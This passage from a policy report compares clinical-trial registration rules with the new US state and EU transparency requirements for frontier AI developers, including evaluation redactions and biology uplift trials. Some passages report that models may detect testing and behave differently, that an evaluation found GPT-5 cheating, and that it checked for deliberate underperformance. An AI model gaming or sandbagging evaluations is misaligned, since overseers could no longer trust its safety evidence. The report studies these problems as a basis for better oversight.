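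The report lists three early choices that will shape how the law works: which companies it covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The level of detail matters most for outside checking, as the dispute over the missing tiers shows. State officials also seem to have the least control over it, because SB 53 does not authorise any agency to set minimum contents for a framework. A stricter standard would probably need another law or the companies' agreement.

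Coverage may change sooner, because California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets the definitions, which is difficult under the present computing-power threshold. From the same date, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymised, so readers will not be able to look up what the developer involved in a serious incident had said about the risk.

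## Common standards across countries: WHO, journal editors and the newer AI laws

New York and Illinois have copied most of California's law, and the European Union has a code of practice with similar aims. Clinical trial registration also spread across borders without a treaty. Much of this was due to a small group of journal editors, who had no legal power but could refuse to publish unregistered trials.

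### The journals' ultimatum

By 2004, US law had for several years required sponsors to register trials of drugs for serious diseases, but many companies had not complied. According to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*, the FDA found that between May and July 2004, NIH had registered 95% of the required trials it funded, while drug companies had registered 66% of theirs.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *NEJM*, announced that its journals would stop publishing unregistered trials. From 1 July 2005, researchers had to register a new trial before enrolling the first patient. They had until 13 September to register trials already running. The registry had to have a not-for-profit owner, be free to search online and require a minimum set of data. *The ICMJE and URM* notes that only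 ClinicalTrials.gov met these criteria at first.

Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) compared the registry's contents on 20 May and 11 October 2005, before and after the deadlines. The number of trials rose 73% in under five months, from 13,153 to 22,714. That is about 2,000 new trials a month, compared with an average of about 210 a month since the registry opened in 2000. Many of these were older trials whose researchers were rushing to meet the September deadline, so the pace could not last. But the editors' *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) reported that researchers were still adding more than 200 trials a week in April 2007, about four times the earlier average.

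According to Ganguli's *A Question of Quality*, universities responded most strongly. That makes sense because academic careers depend on publication. A drug company can sell a medicine without a journal article, though it would usually rather have one to show doctors.

The editors' rule had less lasting effect in Japan. *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR* reports that registrations in that Japanese registry peaked around September 2005, then stayed below 40 a month for about two and a half years. They began to rise quickly only in April 2009, when new national ethical guidelines made registration compulsory.

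Journals did not always check that trials were registered, either. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of the trials in ten leading general and specialty journals were unregistered. Another study found that 39% of published trials in a wider range of journals were unregistered. Some of these journals were not members of the committee, which sets policy only for its member journals, although many other journals had adopted its rule.

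### WHO's data set and registry network

The editors adopted a list of required registration items that they had helped the World Health Organization (WHO) to develop. Its 20 items included the sponsor, the treatment, who could take part, the planned number of participants, and the primary and main secondary outcomes. According to *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias*, the editors announced that they would reject a registration with blank fields or "uninformative terminology".

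WHO also linked national registries through its International Clinical Trials Registry Platform. Countries could keep their own "primary registers" as long as each met WHO's criteria, removed duplicate entries and sent its data to a central search portal. In 2007 the editors agreed to accept registration in any primary register, so a researcher in Japan or India could meet a British journal's registration requirement without using an American database. The editors did not accept registration only in one of WHO's smaller "partner" registers, because for-profit companies managed some of those.

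The editors adopted WHO's definition of a clinical trial at the same time. It covers any study that assigns people to a health-related treatment to see how it affects their health, including early safety (phase 1) trials and trials of diets or behavioural treatments. This is much broader than the coverage of the American reporting law, which leaves out phase 1 and behavioural trials.

Since its 2008 revision, the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research, has called for trials to be registered before they recruit participants. It also requires researchers to publish negative and inconclusive results. Ethics committees apply the declaration when they decide whether a trial may start, although it is not a law.

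### Why results did not follow

The journals' method works much less well for results reporting than for registration. Editors can reject a paper on an unregistered trial, but they have no paper to reject if the researcher never writes one.

For a while, the editors may even have discouraged reporting. In 2007 they promised not to treat results in a registry as prior publication if the researcher posted only a table or a structured abstract of under 500 words. Laine and colleagues warned that editors might count anything more detailed as already published. Researchers who hoped to publish in a leading journal therefore had a reason to keep their posted results brief. The editors suggested that anyone interested in registering results consider requiring an abstract for each trial still unpublished two years after data collection ended, but they did not make this a condition of publishing in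 their own journals.

In 2015 WHO issued a stronger call, asking researchers to post a trial's main results in a registry within 12 months of its completion and publish them in a journal within 24 months. In 2017 a group of large funders, including the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the medical research councils of Britain and India, committed in a joint statement to requiring results within 12 months. They also agreed that they could ask applicants for new grants to list their earlier trials and explain any missing results. WHO's 2024 guidance on good practice in trials again calls for trials to be registered and their results reported promptly.

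A funder that checks an applicant's past trials has leverage similar to the journals', because it controls money the researcher wants. But it has no leverage over a company that pays for its own trials or a researcher who doesn't intend to apply again.

### British and French measures

UK figures show that a gap remains between registering trials and reporting their results. The Health Research Authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026) reports that 94% of the 1,346 trials given ethical approval in 2024 were registered or in the process of registering. For trials that ended in 2023, the authority asked whether sponsors had published results on a public registry within 12 months.

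| Sponsor's answer | Share of trials that ended in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Published on a registry | 32% |
| Not published | 44% |
| No final report, so unknown | 24% |

The authority adds the last two rows together when it says that two thirds of the trials have no published results. If every sponsor in the last row had published, 56% of the trials would have published results, so the true share is between a third and 56%. It is probably nearer the lower end, since a sponsor that has not sent in a final report is unlikely to have been more diligent about publishing in the registry. The authority had already raised the response rate from 68% to 76% by following up with sponsors.

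These figures look much worse than the 94% that the Oxford researchers found for large British universities and hospitals in 2021, but the Oxford figure counts late results and covers only drug trials by a few big sponsors, while the new one covers all kinds of trials and sponsors at 12 months. More sponsors (52%) told the authority that they had shared results with participants, or were about to, than that they had put them on a registry, though sharing results with participants does not help doctors or researchers who were not in the trial.

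New British regulations took effect on 28 April 2026. A sponsor of a drug trial must now register it before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. The sponsor must also publish a summary of the results within 12 months of the trial's end and offer participants a version they can easily understand. The registration requirement will change little because 98% of drug trials were already registered, so the law's success will depend on whether sponsors publish their results. The Health Research Authority plans to name those that have not.

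France now cuts funding for sponsors that fail to report trial results. This may improve reporting more than the Oxford tracker's public ranking, which seems to have had little effect there.

Legal penalties elsewhere range from nominal fines to imprisonment and the blacklisting of sponsors, according to Clinical Leader's *Global Trial Disclosure Landscape Grows Increasingly Complex*, a white paper by the data company Citeline. It identifies Rwanda and Kenya as having significant penalties, but finds that most countries do little to enforce their rules.

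### What the newer AI rules require

The AI laws have spread mainly through states copying one another. New York amended its law earlier in 2026 to match California's more closely, and Illinois signed its own on 6 July. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set. All three use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk.

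The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. The table compares the code with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
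|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summaries of the risk assessments, their results, outside evaluators' role and other steps taken | The same four summaries, in a machine-readable format | A summary of risk results and safeguards, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
| When | By the model's release | By the model's release | No fixed date |
| For officials only | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A full report on the model, normally by its release |
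| Outside checks | Optional | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Serious incidents | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger | The same | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

New York legislators repeated California's finding that disclosures should be "standardized" but, like California's, set no format. They did require developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their safety frameworks, a small change that could help watchdogs such as the Midas Project. Illinois requires developers to describe only how they "approach" each topic.

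New York and Illinois also copied flaws in California's law. Both define a critical safety incident almost exactly as California does, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported in all three states.

Illinois has gone furthest on format by requiring machine-readable summaries "to facilitate verification of model claims". But the law does not list any fields, so a text file containing only the sentence "We judged the risk to be low" would probably qualify. Software could collect such files from every developer but could not use them to compare risk assessments. Developers may put their summaries in a system card, but the clause that allows this does not waive the format requirement, so a scanned document would presumably not comply.

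The Illinois audit may be more useful than the format rule. Each year, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and show it the unredacted documents. The auditor must report any material departure from the law, including the rules on summaries, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Illinois would be the first of the three states to require an outsider to check a summary against the evidence behind it. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, although it cannot tie the fee to the findings. An annual audit could also come many months after a model's release, when a newer model may have replaced it.

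The start date for the Illinois summaries is somewhat uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 2027 as the general start date and January 2028 for the safety framework. The act sets no later date for the summaries, so developers may have to summarise assessments under a framework that Illinois does not yet require, though in practice they will have one for California.

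European officials receive far more detail than the American public does. Under the code, a developer must tell the EU's AI Office how it ran and scored each relevant test, how it tried to draw out the model's abilities, and, where possible, how the scores compare with human ones. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test. These requirements overlap heavily with the STREAM standard. A company that has written such a report could not easily claim that a public version would be too much work, though it would have to remove dangerous details.

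The code's requirement for outside evaluators has exceptions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules, explains that developers can do without them if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they cannot find suitable experts.

### Definitions that would block a common format

One form could serve all three American states with almost no changes. One minor difference is that New York counts giving a model to outsiders mainly for research as a release, while Illinois does not if the model itself is the subject of the research. This affects when the form is due but doesn't change its contents.

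Europe covers more models. Its strictest duties start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. In May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and around fifteen more above only the European one, using outside estimates from the research group Epoch AI. These estimates probably miss recent models whose developers don't disclose their computing power. A threshold determines who must fill in a form, but it need not affect the form's contents.

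Europe also covers more risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A shared form could have extra pages for these risks. WHO dealt with the same problem by keeping its data set short and letting each registry ask for more.

Two other definitions are more serious obstacles, and both leave the decision to the developer. The first is what counts as a new model. A developer must report on any "substantially modified" version, but under the state laws it explains in its own framework how it decides when a change is substantial. If two companies each updated a model every month, one might publish twelve reports a year and the other only one, and nobody could tell from the totals which had tested more. WHO, by contrast, could link its registries because researchers everywhere broadly agree on what counts as one trial.

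The second is the capability threshold. The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly both let each developer define its own, as California does. A field called "highest threshold reached" might contain "CB-1" for Anthropic and "Critical" for OpenAI, and a reader could not rank the two. Blood pressure in mmHg, by contrast, means the same thing in every country. A common format would therefore have to include the test results themselves, alongside each company's label.

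In its October report on the three state laws, AEI defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The pace of change is a good reason not to fix thresholds in law, but a weaker reason not to require a few basic fields.

New York has the clearest route to a common format. Its new oversight office has broad power to make rules and may add reporting or publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The office could probably specify fields without new legislation. Developers would have little reason to write a separate version for other states, so New York's form might become the national one. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many companies to follow the strictest common standard, as they did with European privacy law.

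States could also link their confidential files. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators. The linked files would resemble WHO's network of registries, except that only officials could search them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, describes a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would override the three state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports. The post warns that if a court later struck down the federal reporting duties, the ban on state ones could remain in force.

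### Who could refuse an AI developer something it wants

AI developers do not need a journal because they publish system cards on their own websites. A reporting requirement for AI would therefore have to be a condition for getting something else, such as customers, insurance or permission to operate.

Insurers would have a financial reason to read risk-assessment summaries closely. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would estimate the damage without setting a condition for releasing a model. An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that would not share its test results, but Carpenter's proposal does not depend on that.

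Large buyers could refuse to buy a model that lacks an adequate summary. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set terms for the AI they buy, so they could still do this even if their other rules did not survive, though the bill does not require it. No one seems to have proposed a similar requirement for app stores, and it would miss customers who use a model through a website or their own software.

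Governments have the most power to refuse. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before they allow its release. After Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in April 2026, the White House considered reviewing the most capable systems before release, but the order it issued in June set up only a voluntary scheme, according to CSIS.

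The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June, is firmer. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reads it as requiring an independent assessment before a system reaches the market, which is stricter than Europe's reliance on manufacturers' own declarations. LawAI says a single federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would oversee both the auditors and the transparency reports, with $100 million a year. That agency could set a common format and have someone check that reports follow it, a combination that European trial reporting still lacks.

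From January 2027, New York and Illinois will bar large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, but not risk. In New York the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees, or about $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Either state could use the same legal structure for risk-assessment summaries by adding them to the documents a developer must file before it operates there.

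## Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

New York or Illinois could make a risk-assessment summary a condition of operating in the state, but copying the trial rules word for word would cause problems. A trial results record describes what a fixed product did to a group of patients, while an AI summary describes what a changing product might let somebody do. Some of the details in an AI summary would also be dangerous to publish.

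### Dangerous details

A full account of how testers got a model to plan a biological attack might help someone hurt people, whereas a full account of a blood-pressure trial would not. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts the information from biology tests into three tiers in its guidance, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The last column applies these tiers to the invented test of Model X.

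| Tier | Who sees it | Main contents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' background, models tested, main findings, limitations | "Model X answered 57% of 200 virology questions correctly" |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full accounts of who might misuse the model and how; detailed methods and analysis; ways of enhancing the model | The prompts and tools that raised the score |
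| 3 | The developer and, in some cases, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses, training data, private test sets | A phrase that gets past the safeguards |

Most of a trial-style results record would fit in the first tier. An attacker learns very little from the number of questions, the average score or its margin of error.

The right tier for eight of the 18 listed items may depend on the test's result. If a developer finds that its model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want it to publish more than usual so that outsiders can check the claim. If it finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it may publish little beyond an overall risk level. In a drug trial, this would be selective outcome reporting. AI developers have a much better reason for it, but the public record would still contain detailed accounts of reassuring tests and vague accounts of alarming ones.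 Registering each test in advance would help, because readers could then see when a developer had withheld a result.

Trial law also allows redaction and delay, mostly to protect commercial interests. An American sponsor can redact trade secrets in a protocol but not the required results, and a certificate of delay lasts two years at most. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests that testers could disclose a specific weakness in a model more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A time limit seems reasonable for a flaw in one product, but it would not work for a method of making a weapon, which could be just as dangerous two years later.

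The hazard is therefore a good reason to keep parts of a test protocol private, but not to omit the table of results. It is also only one reason for secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum cites "proprietary concerns" as well as misuse when it recommends keeping training data private. Its tiers also reflect the views of the companies that would have to report.

### Who holds the data

Turner's team could measure the bias in articles about antidepressants because companies seeking approval had to give the FDA their data. Someone outside the company can therefore check whether the public account of a drug is fair, unless the company never applied for approval.

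No American agency routinely receives the data behind an AI risk-assessment summary. The EU's AI Office gets a detailed report on each model, which is closer to what drug regulators receive, but that report is still the developer's own account. For now, the best outside checks come from groups that developers choose to give access to.

The most thorough outside assessment so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave the evaluators internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Most of the evaluators concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the evaluators had found most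 informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

The published evidence leaves a lot of room for doubt. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The unpublished evidence may justify more confidence, but readers have to trust the evaluators on that.

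METR had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sponsors who redact trial protocols could learn from this. But Anthropic redacted the main evidence, whereas a trial sponsor may not redact the results it is required to report.

In November, a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

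The same investigation found a gap between a public summary and the private evidence. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The evaluators calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

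In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it found that the report understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This is mild spin. The public sentence was probably true, and Anthropic itself gave the evaluators the means to criticise it. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a factor of 1.2 or 1.97, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each. A required one-line field for the central estimate and its range would have removed the ambiguity.

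The terms for outside evaluators also vary from one review to the next. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the October review of another section of the August report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions beyond those the evaluators noted. A drug company cannot negotiate with the FDA like this over whether to submit its trial data.

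The precedent's main weakness is that no independent body holds the data behind AI summaries. Nobody can therefore measure bias in them as Turner's team measured it in journal articles, and a misleading summary may look like an honest one for years. A legislature could change this, and the Illinois audits, which begin in 2028, will at least let someone outside the company see unredacted documents.

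### What a low score means

The drug tested in a phase 3 trial is normally the one that patients will later take. If a company modifies a drug, it has to run new studies to show that the old evidence still applies, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on trials. An AI developer can give a model new tools or instructions overnight, and its customers can add their own. An evaluation score therefore applies only to the version and setup that were tested.

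The essay also shows that a failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability proves little. Suppose each team of attackers has a chance *p* of getting useful help from a model. The chance that *n* independent teams all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they all do, the highest value of *p* still plausible at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). After ten failures, the true success rate could be as high as 26% by the exact formula. To show that fewer than one team in 1,000 would succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

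The experiment would cost about $3 billion at $1 million per attempt, the essay's figure for a well-funded group. No developer is likely to pay for that. Amateurs are much cheaper to recruit, and players of one online game have made more than a million attempts to trick a chatbot, but their results are weak evidence of what experts could do. Developers will probably continue to rely on small teams of expert attackers, so readers need to know how many people tried and for how long.

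Drug researchers can also check their indirect measures against the outcome that matters, for example by following patients to see whether a fall in blood pressure prevents strokes. AI evaluators measure a model's answers to virology questions, but checking how well those answers predict an attack would mean waiting for attacks to happen. Drug testing offers little help with this problem because its purpose is to protect patients, not to find out how somebody might use a drug against others.

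Unlike a drug, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes such underperformance as unlikely, but says the review found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

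Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to AI models than any drug is, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution while the tests lasted. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case as a warning about manipulated safety evidence. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone at its developer intending it. The measurement problem also seems to be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

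For these reasons, a single score is less informative than a drug's average effect. A reporting form is still just as useful, because a score that depends on the setup needs more explanation. The form for Model X could also include a field for any check for deliberate underperformance.

### Timing and the number of reports

American trial results are normally due a year after the final measurement. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so they can still use results that arrive late. Anthropic released a model in September 2026 and its successor in November, so a report on the first model a year after its release would have little practical use. California's deadline is the day of release, which suits AI much better.

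Even that may be too late, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. Brinsa notes that METR's assessment gives the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models that the company never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic earlier estimated the pace of improvement at about 1.7 times the old rate, and that adding recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. An outsider who saw only released models would have underestimated the trend, much as a doctor who saw only published trials overestimated how well antidepressants worked.

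Doctors also rarely have to rely on one trial. Researchers pool the results of many, so a lucky result in one has less influence. Only a few developers publish AI risk summaries, and they test different models in different ways, which leaves very little to pool. A meaningful rate of missing results would also be hard to calculate from so few models. The Oxford tracker covered thousands of trials, whereas CSIS counted three models above the American computing threshold in May 2026.

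The small number of AI summaries limits statistical analysis, but it helps enforcement somewhat because a watchdog can read every summary in full. The Midas Project found OpenAI's missing risk tiers this way. Nobody could read thousands of trial records as closely.

### Which result the company wants

A drug sponsor wants its trial to show a benefit, so a sceptical reader knows which way its report is likely to be biased. An AI developer has mixed interests. A dangerous finding may delay a release or require expensive safeguards, but it also advertises how powerful the product is. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), an article for investors about the August Risk Report, mentions that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems. This raises concerns about automated research, but it also makes Claude more attractive to customers.

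Drug companies and AI developers also have different incentives to test well. A company testing a blood-pressure drug has a commercial reason to run a sensitive trial, because if it recruits too few patients or measures them carelessly, it will probably miss a real benefit and lose money. An AI developer that tests carelessly for dangerous capabilities is more likely to get a low score, which would allow it to release the model under its own policy.

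A drug's side effects are a better match, because a sponsor would rather not find any. The US results record has mandatory fields for harms, and the field for deaths seems to have improved reporting. Lawmakers who want a precedent for AI reporting should therefore pay more attention to the tables of harms than to the primary outcome.

### Randomised uplift studies

The comparison with trials works best for randomised uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI. Random assignment is valuable because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Brinsa reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. In METR's 2025 randomised trial, software developers took 19% longer on tasks with AI although they felt faster, according to METR's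 progress report. AI tools have improved enormously since, so that slowdown is out of date, but there is no reason to think people have become better at timing themselves.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices used low-risk materials to attempt five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. All could use the internet, and the 77 in the AI arm could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

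The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did. Hong and colleagues had planned the study assuming that about 40% would succeed with AI and about 19% without it. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results looked better for AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI and 55% of those without it succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a significant difference. A later analysis of all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A company could quote the primary outcome to reassure regulators or the cell-growing task to impress customers.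 Readers can tell which comparison was the main test because the researchers registered it beforehand.

| Trial rule | What Hong and colleagues did | Could the rule apply unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Register the study and its primary outcome | Registered both before participants started | Yes |
| Report the flow of participants | 153 assigned; 128 met the attendance requirement | Yes |
| Describe participants at the start | 81% undergraduates; 84% with very little biology experience | Yes |
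| Report each planned outcome by arm | Reported them, including the disappointing ones | Yes |
| Publish the analysis plan | Published the plan and the code | Yes, if the plan contains nothing hazardous |
| Report within a year | Reported about six months after the last session | Yes, but newer models may exist by then |
| Identify the treatment | Listed the models; two joined during the study | No, it needs dated versions |
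| Report whatever the result | An advisory board authorised publication | No, it needs an exception for hazards |

A dated public record would be as useful here as in medicine. After the last session, the researchers cut the success threshold for one task to a fifth of its original value because the materials they had supplied made the first target unrealistic. They say they did this before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen a threshold to favour either arm. A registry entry from that date would let readers confirm the order of events.

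The treatment is harder to keep constant in an AI study than in a clinical trial. The AI arm gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the study ended. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study, and points out that existing standards for medical trials assume a treatment that does not change. Fixing the version gives a cleaner comparison, but makes the result slightly less representative of real use, because people switch to better models when they can.

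The rule on publication would need the most care. The study's advisory board included biosecurity experts and one representative from each of two funders. One of the two was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the kind of product the study tested. There is no sign that the board interfered, and it approved a result that did not support predictions of a large effect. A law could still require that such boards have no members from funders and that the registry show when a board has blocked a result.

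The Frontier Model Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies private or sharing them only within trusted networks. Hong and colleagues published their methods at length, which suggests that the recommendation is too strict for studies with low-risk materials.

Some researchers reject the clinical model altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial run with volunteers, argues that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". On this view, regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer, so researchers should describe in detail how AI changes what people do. This is sensible advice for small studies such as *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which had groups of only 10 and 47 people. But developers make yes-or-no decisions about safeguards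 when they judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. Researchers can also register a primary outcome and still describe everything else they saw.

US trial law does not cover uplift studies like this one, because they do not test a drug or device. Hong and colleagues still needed approval from an ethics board, as medical researchers do. Ethics boards could make public registration a condition of approval without a new law, but this would not cover automated benchmarks, which have no human participants.
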